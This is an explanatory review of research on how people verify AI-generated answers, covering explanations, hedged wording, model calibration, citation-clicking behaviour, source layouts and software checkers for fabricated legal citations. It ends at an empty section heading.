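Some clinicians' daily work now includes reviewing and editing AI-drafted replies to patients' messages before sending them. Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and opportunities for generative AI in patient messaging systems* quotes a researcher, Bitterman, who warned that as clinicians rely more on such drafts, they could miss errors that harm patients.

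Most of the research has not measured how well physicians check AI answers. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies, published between 2023 and 2025, of AI-drafted replies. In real-world pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they did use. The studies commonly measured how much of the text clinicians changed and how long the messages were. Heavy editing is not reliable evidence of careful checking, because a clinician can rewrite the greeting and shorten two paragraphs but still miss a wrong dose.

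Larger datasets have the same limitation. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care physicians, in which researchers compared AI drafts with real replies. This comparison can show how good the drafts are, but not how many of their errors clinicians catch.

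## Explanations, contradictions and stated doubt in chatbot answers

Unlike CORA, most chatbots explain their answers without being asked, and their wording can make an answer sound certain or doubtful. Users can check this text without opening anything else, so its content may affect how many errors they catch.

### Explanations and sources tested separately

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT (GPT-4o) to answer factual and mathematical questions. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of 48 tasks, and participants ended up agreeing with it in nine of those. One question asked how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size, and one participant accepted its answer until a source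 revealed the mistake.

The researchers then ran a preregistered experiment with 308 American adults from Prolific, not selected for professional expertise. Each person answered eight two-choice questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered these questions correctly.

A fictional chatbot called Theta suggested an answer to each question. Participants did not know that half of its answers were wrong. Every participant saw right and wrong answers presented alone, with an explanation, with links to three sources, and with both. ChatGPT wrote the explanations. The links came from the AI search engine Perplexity and led to real, relevant pages.

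| Answer shown with | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Error detection rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 78.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong, while sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. The detection rates are low partly because the wrong answers sounded more plausible than the right ones (first row), so the differences between rows are more informative than the rates.

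Giving explanations as well as sources, as legal AI assistants usually do, raised acceptance of right answers by 6.5 percentage points compared with sources alone, but lowered the error detection rate by 8.7 points. If accepting a wrong answer is as harmful as rejecting a right one, the combination is better once the AI is right more than about 57% of the time (where 6.5*p* = 8.7(1 − *p*)). If it is ten times as harmful, the threshold rises to about 93%. These thresholds are rough because the differences behind them are small.

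Explanations and sources also made people less likely to ask a follow-up question. When a wrong answer came on its own, 65.3% of participants wrote one, compared with 25.6% when it came with an explanation and sources.

### Contradictions within an explanation

Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, while none of the 12 for right answers did. One, for example, included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, a share of about half. Another included the claim that skin contains a higher percentage of water than lungs, followed by figures of 64% for skin and 83% for lungs.

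Participants accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. With no explanation, they accepted 73.2%, averaged across the versions with and without sources. Contradictions therefore roughly cancelled the increase in acceptance that explanations caused, but participants still accepted most of the answers that the figures below them disproved. The evidence is limited because the contradictions arose by chance in only three questions, whose wrong answers may have been easier to doubt anyway.

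As Fok and Weld would predict, a contradiction can help because it makes an error easy to find. A reader can tell that at least one of two contradictory statements is false without opening a source or knowing the subject.

People catch more contradictions when someone asks them to look for errors. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 crowdworkers an AI's moral judgement of a scenario with a picture, along with the AI's explanation. The researchers had inserted an error into most of the explanations, and they asked the crowdworkers whether the explanation contained a factual or logical error.

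| Explanation | Participants who reported an error |
| --- | --- |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |
| Missing step | 39.4% |
| No inserted error | 15.5% |

The tasks differed too much to show that the question itself made people more alert, but a tool could easily ask users whether anything in an answer conflicts. Asking would not help much with omissions, which were the most common error in the unedited model-written explanations the researchers examined.

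### When polishing removes the warning

Developers have a reason to make answers read smoothly, because people tend to like fluent, detailed explanations. But removing a contradiction does not necessarily correct the error behind it.

Suppose an AI answer states that under *Marlow* a landlord forfeits the deposit even if the tenant left no forwarding address. Two paragraphs later, it adds that the court limited its ruling to landlords who knew where the tenant had gone. A lawyer who reads both sentences will see that they conflict. If the system revises its draft for consistency, it could correct the first sentence or delete the second. Deleting the second would leave the false rule in place and remove the only visible sign that it is wrong.

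A safer tool would recheck the source whenever it finds a contradiction, and show the user any conflict it cannot resolve. Kim and colleagues suggest detecting contradictions automatically and highlighting them, though they did not test this. Detection seems feasible, since the six models Park and colleagues tested found 70% to 94% of the contradictions. The models found only 30% to 68% of the omissions, so an answer with no highlighted conflicts could still be seriously incomplete.

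### Hedges and confident wording

A system can also warn the user by expressing doubt. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that the exact wording makes a large difference. People relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% of those that began "I'm fairly sure it's", and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". All the published percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, but that is enough to establish a difference this large.

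Tone may also affect how closely people read. Park and colleagues reworded their explanations to sound hedged, neutral or confident. Participants reported an error in 50.4% of the hedged explanations, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones, although their agreement with the AI and their trust in it hardly changed. These figures are too low to cover only flawed explanations, so they probably include the error-free ones. If so, confident wording may have reduced false alarms as well as the number of errors caught.

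Hedging every answer would make people accept fewer right answers too. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) therefore tested whether it matters which answers are hedged. They recruited 210 people in the UK through Prolific, again without seeking professionals. Participants read recorded exchanges in which a person told GPT-4.1 which puzzle piece to place but could not see the pieces the model was choosing from. Participants then judged whether the model had picked the right piece and whether to accept the move.

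| What participants saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The AI's usual message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| The message and a precise description of the chosen piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| The same, with hedges on about half the wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| The same, with hedges where the model was most uncertain | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| The usual message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% |

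The usual message often just repeated the person's instruction, so participants accepted right and wrong moves equally often. A precise description let them compare the chosen piece with the one requested. Stating doubt about wrong moves helped further, but the researchers could do this only because they already knew which moves were wrong.

A real system would have to rely on something like the model's own uncertainty. Compared with the description alone, hedges based on that uncertainty reduced acceptance of wrong moves by 7 percentage points and acceptance of right moves by 18.5. GPT-4.1's uncertainty was no better than chance at separating right from wrong moves in this experiment, so the hedges made people accept fewer moves without helping them identify the wrong ones.

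### Whether stated confidence matches accuracy

A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Good calibration is not enough to guide checking. A model that was right half the time and always reported 50% confidence would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would not help a lawyer decide which answers to check first. To be useful for that, the scores have to be higher when the model is right than when it is wrong.

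Poelitz and colleagues measured both properties on a larger set of moves. When choosing a piece, GPT-4.1 assigned its choice an average probability of 97%, but it was right only 53% of the time. When the researchers asked it separately how likely each piece was, its average confidence in the chosen piece was 55%, much closer to its accuracy.

Even these better estimates were weak at identifying errors, and the newer GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 had the same problem. A rule that hedged the more uncertain half of each model's moves would have hedged 57% to 68% of the wrong ones, but also 41% to 48% of the right ones. Suppose a lawyer has 100 citations, ten of them wrong, and a similar rule hedges 60% of the wrong ones and 45% of the right ones. It would hedge about 46 citations, including six wrong ones, and leave four wrong ones among the rest. About 13% of the hedged citations and 7% of the others would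 be wrong, so the lawyer would still have to check both groups.

The models' uncertainty was an especially poor indicator of error when several pieces looked alike. Adding look-alikes raised the error rate from 19% to 50% but barely changed the models' uncertainty, because they often chose a wrong piece almost as confidently as they chose the right one. Legal research could present a similar problem when two decisions have nearly the same facts but different holdings.

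Some direct evidence comes from law. In early 2026 John and colleagues gave three chatbots 60 problems in Indian contract law and asked for a verdict and a confidence score from 1 to 10.

| System | Wrong verdicts out of 60 | Wrong verdicts with confidence of 9 or 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT with GPT-5.2 | 7 | 4 |
| Perplexity | 14 | 9 |
| Meta AI | 19 | 19 |

A lawyer who checked only the answers with scores below 9 would have missed all of Meta AI's errors and more than half of the other two systems'. All three did worst on ten problems about recent changes in the law. In one, Perplexity invented a seven-day period to fix a breach, where the statute requires at least 30 days' notice. The prompt told the systems to answer like a Supreme Court judge and give a definitive verdict, which may have inflated their scores. A legal product might do better with another prompt, but its vendor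 would need to show that on legal questions.

The words a model uses to express confidence may be no more reliable than the numbers it gives. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reviews earlier findings that phrases such as "I think" and "probably" do not reliably reflect a model's internal certainty, and that people may understand them differently from how the model uses them.

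### Explanations with deliberate errors

*Explainability for Transparent Conversational Information-Seeking* (Łajewska, Spina and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier experiment that tested whether people notice when the warnings are wrong. In it, 160 crowdworkers each rated ten short answers on fairly familiar topics. The researchers wrote the answers and put factual errors or one-sided claims into some of them. Most participants also saw a source passage, a confidence score and, where relevant, a warning about the answer's limitations.

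For half of those participants, the researchers made all three kinds of explanation misleading:

- **Source:** a passage on the same general topic that did not support the answer.
- **Confidence:** a low score for a good answer or a high score for a flawed one.
- **Limitations:** an irrelevant warning, such as one about outdated sources when the real problem was a controversial topic.

The misleading scores lowered participants' ratings of how well they understood the system's confidence. Unsupportive sources and irrelevant warnings did not significantly change the corresponding ratings, and no participant mentioned the mismatched sources in the comments. The researchers had already excluded 113 submissions for failing attention checks, so inattention does not fully explain this. However, they inferred what people noticed from ratings and comments without asking anyone to find errors, so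 some participants may have seen a mismatch and not mentioned it.

Participants rated answers without explanations as the most useful, even when those answers were flawed. Explanations take time to read and may make people more critical, so a designer who relied on usefulness ratings could remove information that people need to check answers.

### Marking uncertain words

A confidence score for a whole answer does not show which statement is doubtful. Marking individual words or claims would be more precise, but it can mislead in other ways.

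*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment that compared showing uncertainty for individual words, for the relations stated in an answer, and for the answer as a whole. Marking words made people agree with the AI more often without improving their ability to find errors. Marking relations led people to open fewer links and run fewer web searches, and they reported relying more on the AI and its uncertainty information. Some people may have treated the marks as a substitute for checking.

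*SpanUQ* (2026), which describes a method for estimating uncertainty in parts of an answer, warns that readers may assume someone has checked any text the system leaves unhighlighted. Some methods generate several answers and mark the parts that vary between them. These methods give a low uncertainty score to a false claim that the model repeats every time, so a false rule about landlords could appear unmarked beside a correct date that is highlighted. An interface should therefore state clearly that an unmarked claim may still be wrong.

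### Asking the system to explain itself

Conversation might solve these problems, because users can ask about whatever they doubt. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 306 people from Prolific, more than three quarters of whom had no background in machine learning. The participants, who were not recruited as loan officers, judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. They first decided alone, and could change their decision after seeing the prediction of an AI that was right 70% of the time.

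One group saw only the prediction. The other groups could also explore explanations of it, such as which facts about the applicant mattered most or what change would reverse the result. They used a dashboard, a scripted chat, a scripted chat that referred to their own reasons, or a free conversation with a GPT-4 agent. The table uses the same two measures of reliance as the dermatology study.

| Interface | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Average minutes spent |
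| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction only | 35% | 57% | 22 |
| Dashboard | 50% | 29% | 34 |
| Scripted chat | 60% | 23% | 52 |
| Scripted chat using the person's reasons | 52% | 26% | 45 |
| GPT-4 conversation | 48% | 11% | 62 |

Every way of exploring the explanations made people worse at resisting wrong advice. The GPT-4 group did worst, although it spent nearly three times as long on the study as the group with no explanations. Final accuracy was between 62% and 67% in all five groups, with no significant differences. People would have done better by accepting every prediction.

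The GPT-4 group also understood the AI less well than the other groups with explanations. The three facts its participants considered most important matched the AI's actual priorities significantly less closely. He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand something better than they do. They did not measure the illusion directly, and they added the GPT-4 group after preregistering the rest of the experiment.

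The kind of explanation may matter as much as the conversation, because participants could learn how the AI had weighed an applicant's income or credit history, but not whether its decision was right.

Follow-up questions did not help much in the think-aloud study by Kim and colleagues either. Participants repeated their tasks with suggested prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain why its answer might be wrong. They gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 tasks. In the other three, they switched from a wrong answer to the right one, and in two of those ChatGPT had given the right answer the second time. Participants' confidence rose in 19 tasks and fell in eight. Some felt more confident because ChatGPT had repeated itself.

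## Whether users open the citations, and how layout changes this

Asking a chatbot to explain itself only produces more of its own text. A citation leads to a source the chatbot did not write, but the user has to read enough of it to notice an error in the answer. Most research on whether people do this relies on logs of their mouse movements. Hovering over a citation may show a web address or a short preview, while clicking usually opens the source. A few researchers also measure how long people spend reading it.

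### Clicks in everyday use

Google now shows AI summaries, with links to sources, above many search results. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analyzed the March 2025 browsing records of 900 American adults. The adults clicked a link in the AI summary on 1% of visits to results pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. The 1% could be a little low, because Pew reran the searches in April to find the summaries' links and matched clicks against only the first three.

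Google shows summaries more often for some kinds of search, so Pew's comparison cannot prove that they reduce clicks. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested whether they do by using a browser extension to hide the summaries from a randomly chosen group among 1,065 Americans. On searches that triggered a summary, people who could see it clicked ordinary results 0.38 times per search, versus 0.61 for those who could not. Hiding the summaries did not change how people rated their search experience.

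Many of these searches needed no verification, since few people would check what an AI says about a film's running time. But the experiment shows that people often read a written answer instead of the pages beneath it.

The closest evidence on professional work comes from Asta, a research assistant made by the Allen Institute for AI. In *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026) analysed nearly 259,000 queries from February to August 2025. One of Asta's tools, ScholarQA, answers scientific questions with a cited report. Clicking a citation opens a card with excerpts from the paper and a link to its page on Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine.

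Users followed at least one of these links in 5.5% of the reports that a language model judged good and 3.9% of those it judged poor. If users clicked mainly to find errors, they should have clicked more often in the poor reports. Haddad and colleagues treat clicks as a sign of satisfaction, and many clicks may just mean that the user found a paper worth reading.

These figures leave out people who read only the excerpts. Clicks on the excerpts rose by 27% between users' first and fourth queries, so some users apparently learned to look at the evidence. In Asta's other tool, which lists papers with short summaries, clicks through to papers fell by 24% over the same period, perhaps because users got enough from the summaries. The published logs do not include users' occupations, and some users asked for help with a student thesis.

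People may rarely open references even when asked to judge an answer's accuracy. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, asked 12 undergraduates to evaluate the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. Interaction rates were highest for ChatGPT's references, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. The students often agreed with an answer without looking at its references, and their satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for Qwen, whose references the researchers had rated least accurate. The sample was very small, and the students may have known enough to judge some answers without checking references, such as the answer about why leaves change colour in autumn.

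### Trust in citations that nobody checks

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether citations make people trust an answer more, even when the citations are irrelevant. In March 2024, 303 participants recruited through Prolific each asked ten questions of their own and rated their trust in GPT-4's answers from 1 to 10. Depending on their group, they saw zero, one or five citations.

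GPT-4 wrote its answers without using the cited pages. The researchers found those pages afterwards by searching Google for the text of each answer. For some participants, they replaced these pages with random ones found for other people's questions.

Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could be due to chance. After adjusting for participants' characteristics, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by about 0.13 (0.394 − 0.268). A gain of 0.13 could easily be due to chance, although the abstract says that trust increased even when the citations were random. The analysis treated each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes small differences look more certain than they are.

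Participants checked the citations on only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any (9.8%). A "check" meant moving the pointer over a citation number, which displayed a web address, so even this figure overstates how often they read the sources. Since they checked so few, most of the extra trust probably came from seeing that citations were there.

Of the participants who saw five citations, 58% checked at least once, compared with 25% of those who saw one. People may check more when they see five citations, but five citation numbers are also easier to touch by accident than one.

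In a study by Ding and colleagues, people gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they checked. The abstract says trust decreased when participants checked, which could suggest that checking lowered their trust. The result fits equally well with the theory the researchers were testing, that people monitor what they already distrust. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations because the researchers did not assign anyone to check.

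Participants' trust in later answers did not fall significantly after they checked a random citation, even though its address belonged to a page about someone else's question. This counts against the idea that checking lowered trust. Perhaps the address alone did not reveal the mismatch, or participants did not care.

### Four ways to display sources

All nine chatbots that Ouyang and Narechania studied put references within the text, but they differed in what else they showed and where. *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (He and Liu, 2025) compared four layouts, each with a source card that showed the source's title, website and a short extract.

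- **Collapsible list:** the cards stay out of sight until the user clicks a "Used Sources" button at the top of the answer.
- **Hover card:** a card appears when the user hovers over a citation.
- **Footer:** all the cards appear below the answer.
- **Aligned sidebar:** the cards stay beside the answer, level with the citations they belong to.

The researchers recruited 394 Americans through Prolific, including a group that saw no sources. Participants had to exchange at least four messages with a chatbot that ran on Perplexity's sonar-pro model and write at least 50 words on a policy question. The topics were universal health care, stricter regulation of misinformation on social media, and the clinical use of gene editing that affects future generations.

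On average, participants hovered over sources 26.7 times with the footer, 24.0 with the sidebar, 5.2 with hover cards and 3.8 with the collapsible list. Clicks were rare in every layout, and most participants never opened a source. Clicks per person ranged from 0.32 with hover cards to 0.85 with the collapsible list, even though the list had the fewest hovers.

This is probably because a hover card already shows the title and an extract, so readers have less need to open the source. More clicks can therefore mean that a layout shows less information at first, rather than that people are checking more carefully. Hover counts are also hard to interpret, because people can easily move the pointer over large, always-visible cards by accident, for instance when they go to type the next question.

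Before and after the task, participants also rated their knowledge of the topic, interest in it and agreement with the proposal. He and Liu report that the footer and sidebar reduced self-reported knowledge gains compared with showing no sources, but that this effect reversed as the number of citations grew.

The reported reduction is the estimate for a conversation with no citations, in which there would be no sources to display. The sidebar's estimated effect on knowledge is −1.93 with no citations and rises by 0.08 with each citation, so it reaches zero at about 24 citations. The footer's effect reaches zero at about 26. Conversations in the researchers' next study, which used the same model and topics, averaged about 26 citations. If the conversations in this study were similar, neither layout made much difference to how much a typical participant reported learning.

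The negative effects on interest seem more robust, because the same calculation gives a break-even point of about 40 citations for hover cards and the sidebar.

The sidebar was also the only layout that significantly increased participants' agreement with the proposal they were writing about. It would be worrying if a verification tool's visible sources persuaded people who do not open them, but the estimated increase of 1.89 is again for a conversation with no citations. At 26 citations, the estimate falls to about 0.3, although this decline could be due to chance.

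### When users have to cite the sources

*Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026) gave 372 new participants the same topics and a similar writing task, but required them to cite at least four different sources. Participants first watched a video on how to open and check sources in their layout. They could then drag a citation from the chat into their essay.

| Average per participant | Collapsible list | Hover card | Footer | Sidebar |
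| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Citations in the chatbot's answers | 26.5 | 26.4 | 25.7 | 26.9 |
| Hovers over cards and citations | 23.7 | 22.8 | 36.1 | 41.1 |
| Reading sessions | 4.5 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Seconds spent reading sources | 69 | 23 | 41 | 52 |
| Citations in the essay | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

People in the hover-card group each cited at least four sources but averaged 1.2 reading sessions, so as a group they opened at most about 30% of the sources they cited. For the rest, they relied on the chatbot's answer and perhaps the extract on the card. A lawyer who did this in a brief would be citing cases without opening them. The collapsible group averaged 4.5 sessions, but the number varied so widely between people that a minority may have done most of the reading.

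The task seems to have mattered at least as much as the layout. Participants in the earlier experiment, who did not have to cite anything, clicked an average of 0.85 times with the collapsible list and 0.32 times with hover cards. In the later experiment, which added the citation requirement and the video, participants opened sources roughly four to five times as often in these two layouts. The comparison is rough because the two studies recruited different people, but it fits the rule that people check more when they have more reason to.

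He and Liu suggest that the footer supported longer, uninterrupted reading, because its sessions averaged 11.7 seconds, compared with 7.0 for hover cards. But dividing total reading time by the number of sessions gives about 18 seconds for both, so the published averages probably count people who never opened a source as zero. In 18 seconds, someone reading 250 words a minute gets through about 75 words, which may be enough to confirm a date but not to find out whether a court limited its holding two pages later.

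The researchers also analysed the order in which people explored sources, read them, cited them, wrote and sent messages to the chatbot. After an action in the essay, people next explored sources 52% of the time with the sidebar, compared with 32% with the collapsible list. With hover cards, people went straight back to writing after adding a citation 39% of the time.

He and Liu interpret this as a trade-off in which hover cards interrupt writing less, while the sidebar encourages people to check as they write. The pattern is plausible, but most "exploring" was hovering, and some of that may have been the pointer crossing the sidebar on its way elsewhere.

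GPT-5.1 then graded the essays on six critical-thinking skills, such as combining sources and answering counterarguments. As the number of citations in the chatbot's answers grew, essays written with the sidebar improved relative to those written with the collapsible list. The sidebar group's estimated scores were lower than the other group's when there were few citations and equal at roughly 18. He and Liu think the sidebar worked as an external memory, so people did not have to keep track of many sources in their heads.

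The researchers randomized the layout but not the number of citations, which depended partly on what people asked. The six skills did not include checking whether a cited source supported the sentence attached to it, so a well-argued essay could score highly with bad citations.

Layout had no significant effect on trust or perceived transparency, but with about 90 people per group, the study could easily have missed a modest loss of trust. He and Liu's conclusion that designers can safely add some friction to encourage checking is therefore too strong. Participants rated the sidebar less useful than the collapsible list when there were few citations.

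### From a click to a caught error

Clicks, time spent on sources and errors caught are different outcomes, and studies of how people use citations have mostly measured clicks.

| Study | Hovers or clicks | Time on sources | Errors caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pew Research Center | Clicks | No | No |
| Haddad and colleagues | Clicks | No | No |
| Ouyang and Narechania | Both | No | No |
| Ding and colleagues | Hovers | No | No |
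| He and Liu, 2025 | Both | No | No |
| He and Liu, 2026 | Both | Yes | No |

The share of errors that users catch through citations depends on how often they open the source behind a wrong answer and how often they then notice the error. Suppose a lawyer gets 100 answers, ten of them wrong, and opens the sources for 12. If she chooses at random and notices 80% of the errors in the answers she checks, she will catch about one of the ten. If a new layout doubles the number of sources she opens but shows her shorter passages, so that she notices only 40% of the errors, she will still catch about one.

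Checking the answers more likely to be wrong would help much more. If five of her 12 checks were of wrong answers, she would catch four errors without opening any more sources. But users would need some sign of which answers are doubtful, and the Asta logs contain little evidence that people find one on their own.

Click counts also miss some checking. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes a design in which clicking a citation opens a panel with excerpts from the page, so users may be able to check a statement without visiting the website. Some users check outside the chatbot. Search Engine Land reports that the design consultancy Nielsen Norman Group watched nine people do research with search engines and AI tools, and that even heavy AI users cross-checked with Google or visited web pages. A lawyer who looks up a case in a separate database would also leave no click in the chatbot's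 log.

Links can therefore be useful even when few people click them. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, links to sources helped people catch more errors. But people can still miss an error after reading the source, as some of the physicians who used CORA did.

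## Software that checks legal citations

If people seldom open the sources behind an AI answer, software could do it for them. Lawyers can already run a draft through programs, some of them free, that flag suspicious citations. The simplest programs only check whether a case exists. Newer ones also use a language model to read the decision.

### Looking up a citation

A simple checker would handle *Marlow v. Quayside Lettings*, 88 State Rep. 412, 419 in three steps:

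1. It recognises the citation by its form: a volume number, an abbreviated series of law reports and a page number.
2. It looks up "88 State Rep. 412" in a database of decisions.
3. It compares the name of the case it finds there with the name in the draft.

Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API* describes the non-profit's free lookup service, which handles the first two steps and which other programs can build on. The service searches CourtListener, the organisation's database of American decisions. It distinguishes a citation it cannot find from one to a series that does not exist, such as "33 Umbrella 422". It also reports ambiguous citations, such as "1 H. 150", which matches one case in the Ohio reports and another in the Hawaii reports. It does not look up statutes, law journals or short forms such as "id.", which refers back to the previous citation.

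A lookup can catch non-existent cases and mismatched names. Finding a wrong pincite, a misquotation or misrepresented content requires the text of the opinion, as Liu, Stammbach and Henderson explain in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*

LawSites' *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI, a Fail Safe Against AI Citation Hallucinations* (2025) describes how the legal journalist Bob Ambrogi tested a commercial checker of this kind. It flagged all the fake cases in the *Mata* filing in about 50 seconds. Ambrogi then added a couple of fake citations to one of his own briefs. The checker caught them but also flagged several real cases. Some had only a Westlaw number, which CourtListener could not match, so they got the same message as the fakes. Another was flagged because the brief had "U.S. Dep't of Justice" where the database had "United States Department of Justice".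 The program scored the two case names as 71.7% similar, below its 80% threshold.

Ambrogi preferred these extra warnings to missing a fake citation. That makes sense for one brief, but a lawyer who sees real cases flagged every week because of their abbreviations may start to dismiss the warnings.

A checker can also mark a citation as uncertain. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, built a lookup tool for academic references that labels partial matches "unresolved". They checked 100 of its labels by hand. Of the 32 references it labelled as existing, 31 existed, and 29 of the 33 it labelled as fabricated were fakes. Of the 35 unresolved references, 16 were fakes, 4 were real and 15 remained unresolved after the manual check. The definite labels were therefore fairly reliable, but the tool left a lot of work for people, because it could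 not resolve 36% to 61% of the references across the four models and five kinds of prompt tested.

### Recall, precision and F1

*Hallucination Detector* (2026) reports that a checker flagged 94 of 100 known fake citations from papers at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. That sounds impressive, but a program that flagged every citation it saw would have scored 100. The test included no real citations, so it could not measure false alarms. A fuller test uses three measures:

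- **Recall** is the share of errors that the checker flags. It is the software equivalent of a person's error detection rate.
- **Precision** is the share of flags that point to real errors.
- **F1** combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). It is high only if both are high.

### The LePhantomCite benchmark

Liu and colleagues created LePhantomCite to measure how well AI finds the five types of false citation they had identified in court files. It contains 1,300 short excerpts with 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 are false. A thousand excerpts come from 245 briefs filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT's release, and the researchers planted errors in half of these excerpts. The other 300 contain AI-written statements of what a case held. The researchers checked these statements against Westlaw and found only 42 correct.

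| Error | How the researchers created it | Number | Recall, GPT-5 | Recall, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-existent case | Invented a series of reports and chose random numbers | 158 | 100% | 93.5% |
| Mismatched name | Swapped in the name or citation of another real case | 189 | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong pincite | Changed the page to an earlier one in the same decision | 177 | 52.8% | 3.6% |
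| Misquotation | Replaced one or two words with synonyms | 167 | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misrepresented content | Had a model alter the holding, or used false AI-written holdings | 416 | 83.2% | 66.4% |

Some of the planted errors are easier to find than real ones. The researchers' example of a non-existent case cites volume 446 of "Cal. Rptr. 4th", a series that does not exist. ChatGPT's citation for *Varghese* gave a plausible place in a real series, so a checker could not have rejected it from its format alone. But the planted misquotations keep the meaning of the original, so they are probably harder to notice than the invented quotations in *Farris*.

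To find the errors, the researchers used an agent, a language model that takes a series of actions and chooses each one based on earlier results. The agent keeps a written record that lists every citation, quotation and stated holding in the excerpt and marks each as correct, false or pending, and it updates this record after every action. It can look up a citation, search CourtListener or the web, fetch an opinion, search within it, read selected lines, take notes or reason about what it has found. It can take up to 30 actions per excerpt.

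In one run, GPT-5 checked a brief that attributed two short quotations to pages 608–09 of *Mohawk*, a Supreme Court decision.

1. The agent looked up page 608 and found nothing, because the database lists cases by their first page.
2. It tried page 599 and found *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter*. It marked both quotations and the page numbers as pending.
3. It fetched the opinion and eventually confirmed both quotations.
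4. The stored copy had no page numbers, so the agent searched the web for them. It still could not confirm the pages, so it left them pending and did not flag them.

GPT-5 averaged 15.3 actions per excerpt, or between four and five per citation. Its recall was 84.4%, compared with 58.2% without the agent's tools, and its F1 was 55.0%.

About six in ten of GPT-5's flags were false alarms. The paper reports a precision of 40.8%, and the recall and F1 scores give the same figure. Both scores count flagged pieces of text in the same 390 test excerpts, so precision equals F1 × recall ÷ (2 × recall − F1), which is 0.550 × 0.844 ÷ (1.688 − 0.550), or 40.8%.

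Some apparent false alarms were real mistakes by the lawyers who wrote the briefs. One had cited "216 F.3d 659" for a case at 276 F.3d 659. Liu and colleagues corrected the answer key for such mistakes, but they checked only flags for non-existent cases, mismatched names and misquotations. If lawyers had also misdescribed some decisions, GPT-5's correct warnings about them would still count as false alarms, and the true precision would be somewhat higher than measured.

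The researchers also tested the newer Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software. It reached 76.1% precision and 62.8% recall. Its F1 of 68.8% was the best in the study, but it missed more than twice as many errors as GPT-5. F1 weights precision and recall equally, so it is a poor guide for a lawyer who would much rather investigate a false alarm than file a false citation.

Lawyers can try something close to the Claude test themselves. *CourtListener is now available inside Claude* (O'Diah, 2026) announced a free connector that lets Claude look up citations in CourtListener's database.

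### False alarms in an ordinary brief

A quarter of the citations in LePhantomCite are false, a much higher share than in most briefs. When errors are rarer, the checker has more right citations to flag by mistake, so a smaller share of its flags are correct. To estimate the effect, we first need to know how often the checker flags a right citation. If the test excerpts have the same mix of citations as the whole benchmark, the calculation for GPT-5 is:

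1. Finding 84.4% of 1,107 errors means about 934 correct flags.
2. If those are 40.8% of all flags, there are about 2,290 flags, of which about 1,356 are false alarms.
3. The benchmark has 3,392 right citations, so GPT-5 raises about 40 false alarms per 100 right citations.

The same calculation for Opus 4.8 gives about six. The table applies these rates to a brief with 100 citations, three of them false.

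| Expected result | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False citations flagged | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| False alarms | 39 | 6 |
| Chance that a flag is correct | 6% | 23% |
| False citations not flagged | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Chance that an unflagged citation is false | 0.8% | 1.2% |

A lawyer using GPT-5 would have to check about 16 flags to find one real error, compared with about four using Opus 4.8. These are rough estimates, and they depend on the mix of errors. Both systems would do better on a brief whose only errors are non-existent cases. The lawyer might also have fewer than 39 correct citations to recheck, because two false alarms can concern the same citation, for instance its quotation and its page number.

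### Paywalls and missing page numbers

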